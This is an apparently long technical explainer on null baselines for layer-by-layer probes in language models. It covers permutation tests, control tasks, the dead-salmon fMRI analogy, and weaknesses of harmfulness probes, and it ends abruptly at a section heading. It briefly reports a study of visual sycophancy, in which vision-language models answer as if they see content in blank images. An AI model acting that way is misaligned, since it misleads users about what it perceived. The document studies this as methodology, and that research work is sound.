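# Null baselines for layer-by-layer probing: testing claims that a concept emerges inside a language model

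## What a layer-by-layer probe measures and what is claimed from it

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. They feed labeled examples to the network, record the numbers it produces internally, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. In a language model, the numbers for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer form a vector called the activation. Training one probe per layer and plotting each probe's performance against depth gives a layer curve. AI safety researchers use layer curves to argue that concepts such as harmfulness and truthfulness "emerge" at a certain depth. A null baseline tests such an argument by running the same analysis on a case built to lack the claimed structure, which shows what result the method gives without it.

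Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes throughout image classifiers and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. A probe resembles a thermometer in that it leaves the network unchanged, but it has no fixed scale, so its score means little without a second score to compare it with.

### From a prompt to a layer curve

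A layer-by-layer probe might start with a set of prompts, half of them harmful (such as requests for help with a burglary) and half harmless (such as requests for help with baking). A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, splits each prompt into tokens and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with eight billion parameters. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

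Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each one reads from the vector and adds its own output back in. They call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. In the notation of Weng, He and colleagues' *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), with a for the attention module's output and m for the MLP's, one layer amounts to

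x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. So a probe at layer 20 may detect information that layer 19 computed or that was already in the embedding.

The probe itself is a weighted sum. Given an activation h, which in a 32-layer model is often a list of 4,096 numbers, it outputs

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b and leaves the network alone. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe sorts prompts by how far they lie along it. Most researchers take h from the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts its next word from that position and attention has had the chance to gather the rest of the prompt there.

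A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labeling of a few hundred training prompts, so a probe's accuracy is informative only on prompts held out of training. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreak prompts get past a model's safeguards, trained its probes on 3,600 prompts and held out 400. Held-out accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. Sampling error on 400 prompts is about two percentage points at most, so the rise is real, but that doesn't establish what it means.

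Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" and on how common each kind of prompt is. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 is four out of six, or 0.67.

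A layer curve usually rises with depth, even though no step of processing can add information about the original input. Alain and Bengio point to the theorem of information theory that establishes this, the data processing inequality. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error nonetheless fell almost without interruption, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The deeper layers held no more information about the image than the pixels did, but they held it in a form that a linear classifier could use. In a language model, the theorem covers all the token positions together, so the last position can still gain information that attention brings from other positions.

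### Five claims from one curve

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Researchers use curves like the one in *NeuroBreak* to support at least five different claims, and each claim needs to be tested against a different null.

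| Claim | Null that could refute it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is readable at this layer | Shuffled labels on the same activations | The shuffled-label probe scores about as well |
| The network computed it; it was not already in the input | Untrained network that keeps the trained embeddings; text-only classifier | Either one matches the probe |
| Training, or safety training, produced it | Untrained network for training as a whole; base checkpoint for safety training | The curve is about as high without that training |
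| The probe reads the concept and not a correlate | Text-only classifier, on prompts where wording and label come apart | The probe follows the wording |
| It appears abruptly at a certain depth | A smooth curve with no jump | The smooth curve fits the layers equally well |

Readability is the weakest claim and the easiest to establish. Weng and colleagues tracked harmfulness through the output of six models. Their probes stayed above chance at every sampled position, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed close to chance.

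Claiming that the network computed the label is riskier, because the words of a prompt can already reveal much about it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measures how far the activations of harmful prompts point along a learned "harm direction". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the value is near zero for roughly the first eight layers and then climbs steadily, which Mohammad and Bayazıt take as a sign that the model resolves harmful intent progressively. But their own results show that much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is available before the first layer. On the same model, a linear classifier on the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP module has acted, reached an average F1 of 79.0. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and balances missed cases against false alarms. Their method, which uses every layer, reached 86.3, and across four models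 the gap was between 4.2 and 7.3 points.

A curve may also start at chance for reasons unrelated to the concept. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, probed the last token and found accuracy close to guessing at the embedding, near 80% after the first layer and above 95% a few layers later. The chat format ends every prompt with the same token, so at the embedding the probe receives the same vector every time and can learn nothing from it. In another of their experiments, which sorted chat-formatted prompts into three classes, the linear classifier scored exactly 0.313 at the embedding in all ten models, which supports this explanation. They took the poor score at the embedding as proof that their classifiers could not overfit, but no classifier can overfit to identical inputs. The jump after the first layer shows that attention had carried information from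 the other words to the last position, but not whether the model had done anything more.

Zhou and colleagues also concluded that pretraining, not safety training, created the readable distinction. Base models, which have been pretrained on text but not yet trained for safety and conversation, gave curves about as high as their aligned versions. Weng and colleagues likewise found no systematic gain in harmfulness AUROC after the later training across 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Together these results are good evidence that safety training did not create the distinction. They are weaker evidence that pretraining did, because testing that requires a comparison with a network with random weights. Probes can do surprisingly well on such networks; when Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before any training, error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers.

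A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Zhou and colleagues took their malicious prompts from three public collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. Harmfulness coincides with authorship in such data, so a probe that detected only a chatbot's writing style could score very well. The usual check is to test the probe on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on the model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8% on held-out prompts from its own source but 7.5% on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, nearly all of which it classified as harmless. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a smaller drop for the residual stream, from 0.89 to 0.60. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) made the opposite error, flagging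 between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The correlate may also be as simple as sentence length, which *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests could account for some of the high accuracies it found in very early layers.

Papers use several terms for the abrupt emergence they claim. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) assigns each concept a "belief point", which falls in later layers for toxicity and in the middle of the network for truthfulness. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which sorts questions by the level of thinking they require, places a "Cognitive Separability Onset" on a curve that starts well above the chance level of one in six because of vocabulary cues. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a "sharp phase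 transition at layer 4" in a model that solves puzzles. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail when applied to later layers, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 transfer almost perfectly, and the paper concludes that the representation is absent before layer 4. The failure to transfer does not establish this by itself, because a probe would also fail if the information were present in both layers but lay along a different direction in each.

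In most of the literature, including the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a "phase transition" is a qualitative change during training or with model size. A phase change in a layer curve occurs between one layer and the next in a single trained network, and evidence for one kind of change is not evidence for the other. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the peak of such a curve, the best layer for a probe, may simply be the layer where the surface wording of the two sets of sentences differs most.

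The table omits two other common controls because they test the probe itself. The first, a control task, replaces the real labels with random but consistent ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing. The score on this task measures the probe's capacity, and subtracting it from the score on the real labels gives the probe's selectivity. The second control projects activations onto a random direction. If this separates harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as the direction the probe found, then the two groups differ along many directions, and the researcher has no grounds for calling the probe's direction "the harmfulness direction".

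### The dead salmon

One of the best-known null baselines in recent science is a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of a dead salmon. fMRI divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in signal while the subject performs a task. Craig Bennett and colleagues were preparing a study of human social perception and needed something to test their scanner on. Laboratories normally use a balloon of mineral oil, but according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the group wanted more varied tissue and eventually chose a whole Atlantic salmon from a grocery store. They ran the full experiment on it, showing the dead fish photographs of people in social situations and asking it what those people felt. They didn't use the data until one of them needed an example of bad analysis for a seminar.

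Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001 and found 16 active ones, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. That many tests at this threshold would produce about eight false positives on average. Because neighboring voxels share noise, false positives tend to form clusters that look like anatomical structures. After the group corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at very lenient thresholds.

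The correction was already standard in every major software package. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies had used it in 2008 and found that 74% had in *NeuroImage* and as few as 60% had elsewhere. Scientific American reports that uncorrected studies had fallen from between 25% and 40% of the literature to 10% by the time the salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, though it is unclear how much the study contributed to the decline. The result showed that a standard pipeline would report social cognition in a subject that had none, and that nobody would notice the error without scanning such a subject.

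Such subjects are easier to find in neural network research, since anyone can fill a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, feature attribution (methods that score how much each part of the input mattered) and searches for "circuits" all returned plausible explanations of random networks, and adds its own demonstration with a randomized language model. It uses "dead salmon" to mean only a full analysis that still yields an explanation when run on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The neural network cases differ from the original salmon study in a way that matters for layer curves. Correcting for multiple tests removed the salmon finding, but it will not remove the result in the harder neural network cases, where the probe beats chance by a wide margin. That result looks unremarkable only when compared with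 the score of a randomized network.

### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four things that can go wrong, of which estimation error is the familiar one. Results vary with the random seed, the dataset and the probe's settings, and researchers run many tests without correcting for them. If layers were independent, a sweep over 32 of them, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive about 81% of the time. Layers are not independent, because the residual stream carries much of its content from one to the next, but reporting the best layer of a sweep still overstates the result.

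Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. For example, if a network encodes harmfulness in a curved arrangement of activations, every linear probe will do badly, and a researcher who uses only linear probes may report that the concept has not emerged yet.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. In Zhou and colleagues' data, "harmful", "taken from a safety benchmark" and "not written by a chatbot" would all sort the prompts the same way, and collecting more prompts from the same sources would not help distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deepest of the four problems because better error bars do not resolve it.

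The remaining failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and claims. The paper's example is treating a linear probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Most disputes over the five claims above are of this kind. The held-out accuracy is usually correct, but the claim based on it is too strong. Explicit nulls address much of this problem, while ordinary statistical practice handles estimation error.

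### Readable and used

A probe that passes every null in the table shows that a concept is readable, but the model may still not use it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure, which doesn't use the model's output once the activations are recorded. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models on data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on the simplest model still recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for the same model trained on ordinary data. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention. A researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activation, or ablate the direction by removing the activation's component along it, h′ = h − (h · d)d, and then check how the model's answers change. *Steering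 the Language Axis* (2026) compares its steering with random pushes of the same length, since any large disturbance may change the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped between 13% and 27% of true-or-false answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. Interventions can also mislead. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left and recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the deletion had not removed the information. When Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In every pretrained model Jiang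 studied, the layer where the variable was easiest to read was not the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

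## Shuffling the labels

Of the five claims, the claim that a label is readable at a given layer takes the least computation to test. The researcher shuffles the labels at random, retrains the probe on the same activations and measures how well it does when there is nothing to learn. This is a permutation test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. It requires refitting a small classifier but not rerunning the language model. However, some ways of shuffling make the null too easy to beat, and even a correct shuffle tests only this claim, which is the weakest of the five.

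### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score on held-out examples. The whole analysis includes every choice that depends on the labels, such as the layer, the token position and the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small).
2. Permute the labels. Each class keeps its size, but chance now decides which example gets which label.
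3. Run the whole analysis again with the permuted labels, making all of those choices afresh, and record the held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new permutations until there are B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that equal or exceed the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The formula comes from ranking the real score among the null scores. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labeling is one more random labeling, and its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that at most b null scores match or beat it is therefore (1 + b)/(B + 1). If none of 200 shuffles reaches the real score, p = 1/201, or about 0.005. If ten do, p = 11/201, or about 0.055.

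A common mistake is to report b/B instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how this inflates false positives. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at or below 0.05 whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, so a test that should have a 5% false positive rate has a 9.5% rate. The problem is worse with many tests. If a geneticist runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them. A researcher who probes hundreds of concepts at 32 layers faces the same problem. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *permutation_test_score* uses the correct formula. It runs 100 shuffles by default, so the smallest p-value it can return with that setting is 1/101.

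Too few shuffles can make a significant result almost impossible to get. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per category, so p could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, and the real score had to exceed all 20 shuffled scores to pass the usual 5% threshold. More shuffles don't help if there are few distinct ways to rearrange the labels. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a model's directions for six moral concepts fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p could not fall below 0.10. The lowest value at any layer was 0.40, which doesn't support the theory but doesn't rule out a small effect. When computing time limits the number of shuffles, *permApprox* (2026) can estimate very small p-values from fewer shuffles by fitting a curve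 to the tail of the null scores.

### Why training accuracy is worthless

Every score in the procedure comes from held-out examples, because a linear probe can usually fit any labeling of its training set when there are no more examples than dimensions. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, for example, Marks (2024) trained probes on 80% of each of two sets of 1,500 statements about cities. That made 2,400 training examples, fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of the activations in the model, LLaMA-2-13B.

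Let h₁ to h₂₄₀₀ be the activations, and let each label y be +1 for true or −1 for false. A probe classifies every training statement correctly if its weights w satisfy

w · hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 2400.

These are 2,400 linear equations in 5,120 unknowns. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, they have a solution for every choice of labels, and the solutions form a 2,720-dimensional space. A probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on the real labels, on labels set by coin flips, or on labels that mark whether the statement's position in the file is odd or even.

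The main exceptions are strong regularization, which may prevent the probe from using the weights it needs, and repeated activations, such as the identical vectors that Zhou and colleagues probed at the embedding. Adding examples helps only gradually. For points in general position (with no special alignment among them), a random labeling still has a 50% chance of being perfectly separable with twice as many examples as weights, or about 10,240 examples here.

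A probe trained on shuffled labels may memorize its whole training set, but that does not help it predict the held-out labels, which were also assigned at random. With two equally common classes, its expected held-out accuracy is about 50%, however flexible the probe is. A held-out score near chance is therefore not a finding about the model, or evidence that the probe was too simple to memorize its training labels.

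### What a pass rules out

A real score well above the shuffled ones rules out overfitting as the explanation, since the shuffled probes could overfit just as easily. The test can also expose leakage, which occurs when information about the held-out labels gets into training. Suppose a researcher picks the 100 dimensions that correlate best with the label across all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If each shuffle repeats that selection, the shuffled probes will also score above chance, which reveals the error.

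The test does not control for confounds. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with authorship, topic and length as well as with harmfulness. In data like that of Zhou and colleagues, where harmfulness coincides with authorship, a probe that detects only writing style will outperform the shuffled probes as easily as one that detects harm.

This test can give a low p-value even when the structure in the data is weak, as scikit-learn's documentation warns. On 2,000 independent held-out prompts, a useless probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points around 50%. A probe that scores 55% will therefore almost certainly beat all 200 shuffles and get the same p-value, 0.005, as a probe that scores 99%. Researchers should report the margin over the null along with the p-value.

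Shuffling labels only among similar tokens can build a particular confound into the null. *Learning to Read Out* looked for categories of word meaning in the vectors that the small model Pythia-160M uses to score possible next tokens. Some categories contain rarer or longer words than others, so a probe might succeed by detecting rarity or length. The control therefore shuffled labels only among tokens that matched on properties such as frequency, length and capitalization. A probe trained on those labels can still use any link between frequency and category, which raises the score the real probe has to beat. The method controls only for confounds that the researcher has thought of and can measure.

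### Random labels in the visual-sycophancy study

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used random labels to defend a probing result with unusually high scores. They studied models that answer questions about images, and replaced the images with black rectangles. The models often answered as if they could see something. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy when other measurements indicate that the model had registered the blank image. To check whether the activations reflected the blank image, they trained a probe at every layer to distinguish 1,000 questions with their real images from the same questions with black ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, peaked at 0.99 or higher in all nine models. In eight of them, it was at least 0.996 after the first layer.

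Scores that high could mean only that a probe can separate any two sets of activations in such a model. To test this, Hong and Quan took the 1,000 activations from questions with real images, randomly labeled half of them 0 and half 1, and trained the same probe in three of the models.

| Model | Layers | Random labels, mean over layers | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 0.486 | 0.451 to 0.516 |
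| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 0.485 | 0.449 to 0.530 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 | 0.478 | 0.450 to 0.513 |

With shuffled labels, no layer exceeded 0.53, so the high scores for the real contrast do not come from a probe that can separate anything. This is not a full permutation test, because the study used a single random labeling and reported no p-value. The 104 layers in the table do not count as 104 shuffles, since they share the same labels and, within each model, much of the same residual stream. Chance alone moves accuracy on 1,000 examples by about 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for means slightly below 0.5 but is far too little to produce 0.99. Using only one random labeling therefore hardly matters here, though it would not have been enough for a real score of 0.56.

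The control also does not show what the probe detected. A black rectangle differs from a photograph in brightness and texture as well as in having no content, so Hong and Quan needed a separate control, with images of random noise, to address that. In their revised paper, they claim only that the activations register the missing image at every layer. They do not claim that the model uses this information, or that it encodes the correct answer without using it. The result also does not support an emergence claim, because the layer curve is flat from the start in eight of the models.

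### Examples that belong together

The ranking argument assumes that, if the labels mean nothing, every permutation is as likely as the real labeling. This assumption fails when examples come in groups. For example, a dataset might contain 100 conversations of 20 turns each, with all the turns in a conversation labeled harmful or all labeled harmless. A probe tested on conversations it has not seen scores 57% across the 2,000 turns. If the researcher shuffles the labels of individual turns, the null scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, and 57% looks highly significant. But if the turns within a conversation are so similar that the probe gets all 20 right or all wrong, the experiment has only 100 independent outcomes, and chance would produce 57 or more correct ones about one time in ten.

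Shuffling labels turn by turn can also hide leakage. If turns from one conversation fall on both sides of the train-test split, the probe can identify the conversation and predict the label it had in training. This inflates the real score, but the null stays near 50% because shuffling gives turns from the same conversation conflicting labels. Giving each conversation a single random label reveals the leakage, because the null then rises above 50% too. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, a 2023 paper on EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), used this design to compare ordinary random splits with splits that keep neighboring samples together.

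The right permutation depends on how the labels are distributed within the groups:

| Data | Labels within a group | What to permute |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, or recordings from one person | All the same | Assign labels to whole groups and copy each label to every row |
| A true and a false version of one statement | Opposite | Flip a coin for each pair and swap both labels or neither |
| Several prompts from one scenario or template | Mixed | Draw one relabeling per group and apply it to every prompt in the group |

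Kong and Li (2026) used the relabeling method in *Same Evidence, Different Target*. Their probe classified prompts by whether a piece of evidence supported a causal claim, challenged it, left it unresolved or concerned a different question. The 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios. For each permutation, they drew one relabeling per scenario, so all of a scenario's prompts with one answer might take another answer's label. They then refitted the probe and scored it on a separate benchmark with unchanged labels. None of the 1,000 permutations matched the real balanced accuracy of 0.654 to 0.659 in any of three models, so p = 1/1001, or about 0.001.

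Shuffling whole groups often gives a much wider null. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) trained probes to diagnose dementia from one vector of 38,912 numbers per participant. The probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia reached an AUROC of 0.670. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels, so p = 10/101, or 0.099. The probe for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, higher than any shuffle.

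scikit-learn's `permutation_test_score` can shuffle labels incorrectly without warning. Its `groups` option exchanges labels only between examples in the same group. This works for pairs and for groups with mixed labels, but it changes nothing if each conversation has a single label. If the fitting involves no randomness, every "shuffled" score then equals the real one and p is exactly 1. Without the option, the function shuffles all the rows individually. A researcher with one label per conversation has to write the permutation by hand or first average each conversation into a single row.

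### Choosing the layer before the shuffle

Papers that probe every layer usually report the score from the best one. Comparing that score with a shuffled-label score from the same layer, or with 0.5, biases the test against the null, because only the real-label score was selected as the highest across layers. Step 3 of the procedure avoids this by using the highest score across layers for each shuffle as well.

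The difference can be large. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models for whether a medical answer was correct. They trained a probe at every second layer, scored all of them on the same 200 held-out statements and reported the best. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer it was between 0.497 and 0.622, compared with 0.710 to 0.770 with the real labels. The highest shuffled score is still below the lowest real one, so their result holds, but the margin is much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

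Sampling error explains much of the rise. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect statements, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 16 independent attempts would average about 0.57. A model's layers are not independent, so the actual figure depends on the model and has to be estimated from the shuffles. The same reasoning applies to tests that consider all layers at once, which matter for claims about a sudden rise.

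Regularization strength, token position and the probe's direction also need to be chosen again for each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) arranged 75 social roles in five levels, from small-scale to large-scale, and used these labels to construct a direction along which the roles should line up. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the test kept that direction and shuffled only the labels, but weaker when it rebuilt the direction for each of 20,000 shuffles. Keeping the direction fixed favored the real labels because the direction had been fitted to them.

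One good method is nested cross-validation, which makes all choices using an inner split of the training data and uses the outer held-out data only for scoring. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) did this in *Have I Seen Enough?*, which probed video models for whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question. They also measured the null AUROC for each of their nine tests instead of assuming it was 0.5, and it ranged from 0.484 to 0.578. In the test with the highest null, the real probe scored 0.827, which was 0.249 above the measured null but would have been 0.327 above an assumed null of 0.5.

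### Accuracy below chance

A null baseline's accuracy can also fall below 50%. When Marks ran the city statements through a version of the model with scrambled weights, some probes did worse than guessing. A commenter asked how that was possible, since a probe should do no worse than chance if the activations contain only noise.

Marks's explanation, which the commenter came to accept, involves statements about India. Suppose five are true and five are false, and a random split puts all five true statements and three of the false ones in the training set. The probe learns that statements mentioning India tend to be true, so it gets the two held-out statements wrong, since both are false. Because "India" and truth are uncorrelated in the full dataset, any correlation between them in the training set means the held-out set has the opposite correlation.

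With eight of the ten statements in training, the chance that four are true and four are false is 5/9. In that case, one true and one false statement are left over, and a probe that uses only the country name gets one of them right. In the other 4/9 of splits, it gets both wrong. Its average accuracy on these statements is therefore 5/9 × 50%, or about 28%.

Marks had not noticed before that randomly splitting a small dataset could produce accuracies far below 50%, and remarked that people make such splits all the time. Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs to check that such low accuracies did not appear with a larger dataset.

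Hong and Quan's layer curves probably contain another case. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the one model that did not start near 1.00, the probe's accuracy at the first layer was 0.19. They call this chance, but chance for two balanced classes is 0.5. This model feeds image information to the text through separate attention modules at certain layers. Before the first of those modules, a question should produce the same activation whether its image is real or black. Each question would then appear twice in the data, with identical vectors and opposite labels. When one copy is in training and the other is held out, a probe that has learned the first copy's label gets the second wrong. Accuracy reaches 1.00 by layer 4, so image information clearly does enter the text activations, but a curve that starts at 0.19 exaggerates the rise. The probe would have scored exactly 0.5 at the first layer if both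 copies of each question had been kept on the same side of the split.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, is the extreme case of this effect. Removing one true statement from a balanced set leaves a majority of false ones, so a classifier that always predicts the majority class is wrong every time. Austin, Pe'er and Korem proved in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2025) that the average training label and the held-out label are always negatively correlated under this method. The bias lowers measured performance and can also distort the choice of regularization. A 2024 preprint of the paper reports that the bias persists when the held-out set contains more than one example. Keeping the class proportions the same in every training set removes this version of the problem but does not balance the labels within each country.

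The India effect distorts some nulls more than others. Shuffling all the labels freely breaks the five-to-five balance within India, which removes most of the effect from the null, but the effect still lowers the score on the real labels. The researcher may then miss a real signal. A null that keeps the real labels, such as a scrambled network, retains the full effect. If that null scores 45% because of the split, a probe on the real model that scores 55% appears to beat it by ten points, but five of those points may come from the split.

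One commenter suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement, so that the contents of one no longer determine the contents of the other, though some statements then appear in both. Experimenters can also balance the split. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, a 2025 neuroscience paper, held out one trial from every condition each time, because an imbalance could push classification well below chance.

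For most probing datasets, the simplest remedy is to split and permute by group. All ten statements about India go on the same side of the split, so the probe is trained either on five true and five false statements about India, and learns nothing from the country's name, or on none at all. The researcher then shuffles the labels separately within each country, which keeps each country's labels balanced. Because the shuffles are independent across countries, the training labels carry no information about the held-out ones, and the expected accuracy of the null is exactly 50%.

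## Control tasks and selectivity

Keeping all the statements about India on one side of the split prevents a probe from using what it memorized about India to score better on the test set. A control task instead makes memorization help on held-out examples, and measures how accurate a probe can be by memorizing alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes of grammar. A probe that labels words by part of speech can learn that the vector for "walk" usually goes with the tag "verb". It will then be right most of the time, even if the vector contains no information about the role "walk" plays in its sentence.

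### Random labels that a probe can memorize

A control task uses the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one. The researcher draws a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and then gives that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "walk" is assigned "adjective", it is tagged as an adjective in every sentence, in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control had about the same mix of labels as the real task.

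Knowledge of grammar is useless here. To succeed, the probe has to recognize the word from its vector and recall the tag from training. It can only guess at words it has not seen before, so its best possible score is the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus whatever it gets by guessing on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

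The real and control scores come from the same kind of probe, trained on the same activations with the same settings. The settings stay fixed, unlike in a shuffled-label test, because the control measures the capacity of the probe that produced the real score.

A control task differs from a shuffle in that its label assignments repeat across the split, but some descriptions omit this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs, which would also fit a shuffle. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gave every token its own random label from four classes, without this repetition. Nothing the probe learned in training carried over to the test set, so the control stayed near chance at every layer and selectivity followed raw accuracy.

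### How much probes memorized from ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model with a layer of word embeddings followed by two recurrent layers that take in the surrounding sentence. They trained probes on the first recurrent layer, using 39,832 sentences with annotated grammar. Some probes were linear and others were MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

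Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog". The control randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. It could not assign each type a fixed position because sentences differ in length. For this task, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, replaced the linear one.

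| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

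Adding a hidden layer improved part-of-speech tagging by 0.1 percentage points and memorization by 21.6. The linear probe was far more selective, but it still got 71% on a task with no linguistic content, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorization. The dependency results are harder to interpret because the MLPs beat the bilinear probe by three to five points on the real task, which may mean that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP for such a task.

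They also tried to make the probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer of the simpler MLP from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy on parts of speech from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its real accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependencies, where it raised the same MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity on parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies.

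Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech but raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference to part-of-speech selectivity. Researchers usually choose such settings to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but that does not necessarily limit this kind of memorizing, because it raises test accuracy too.

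### The two layers change places

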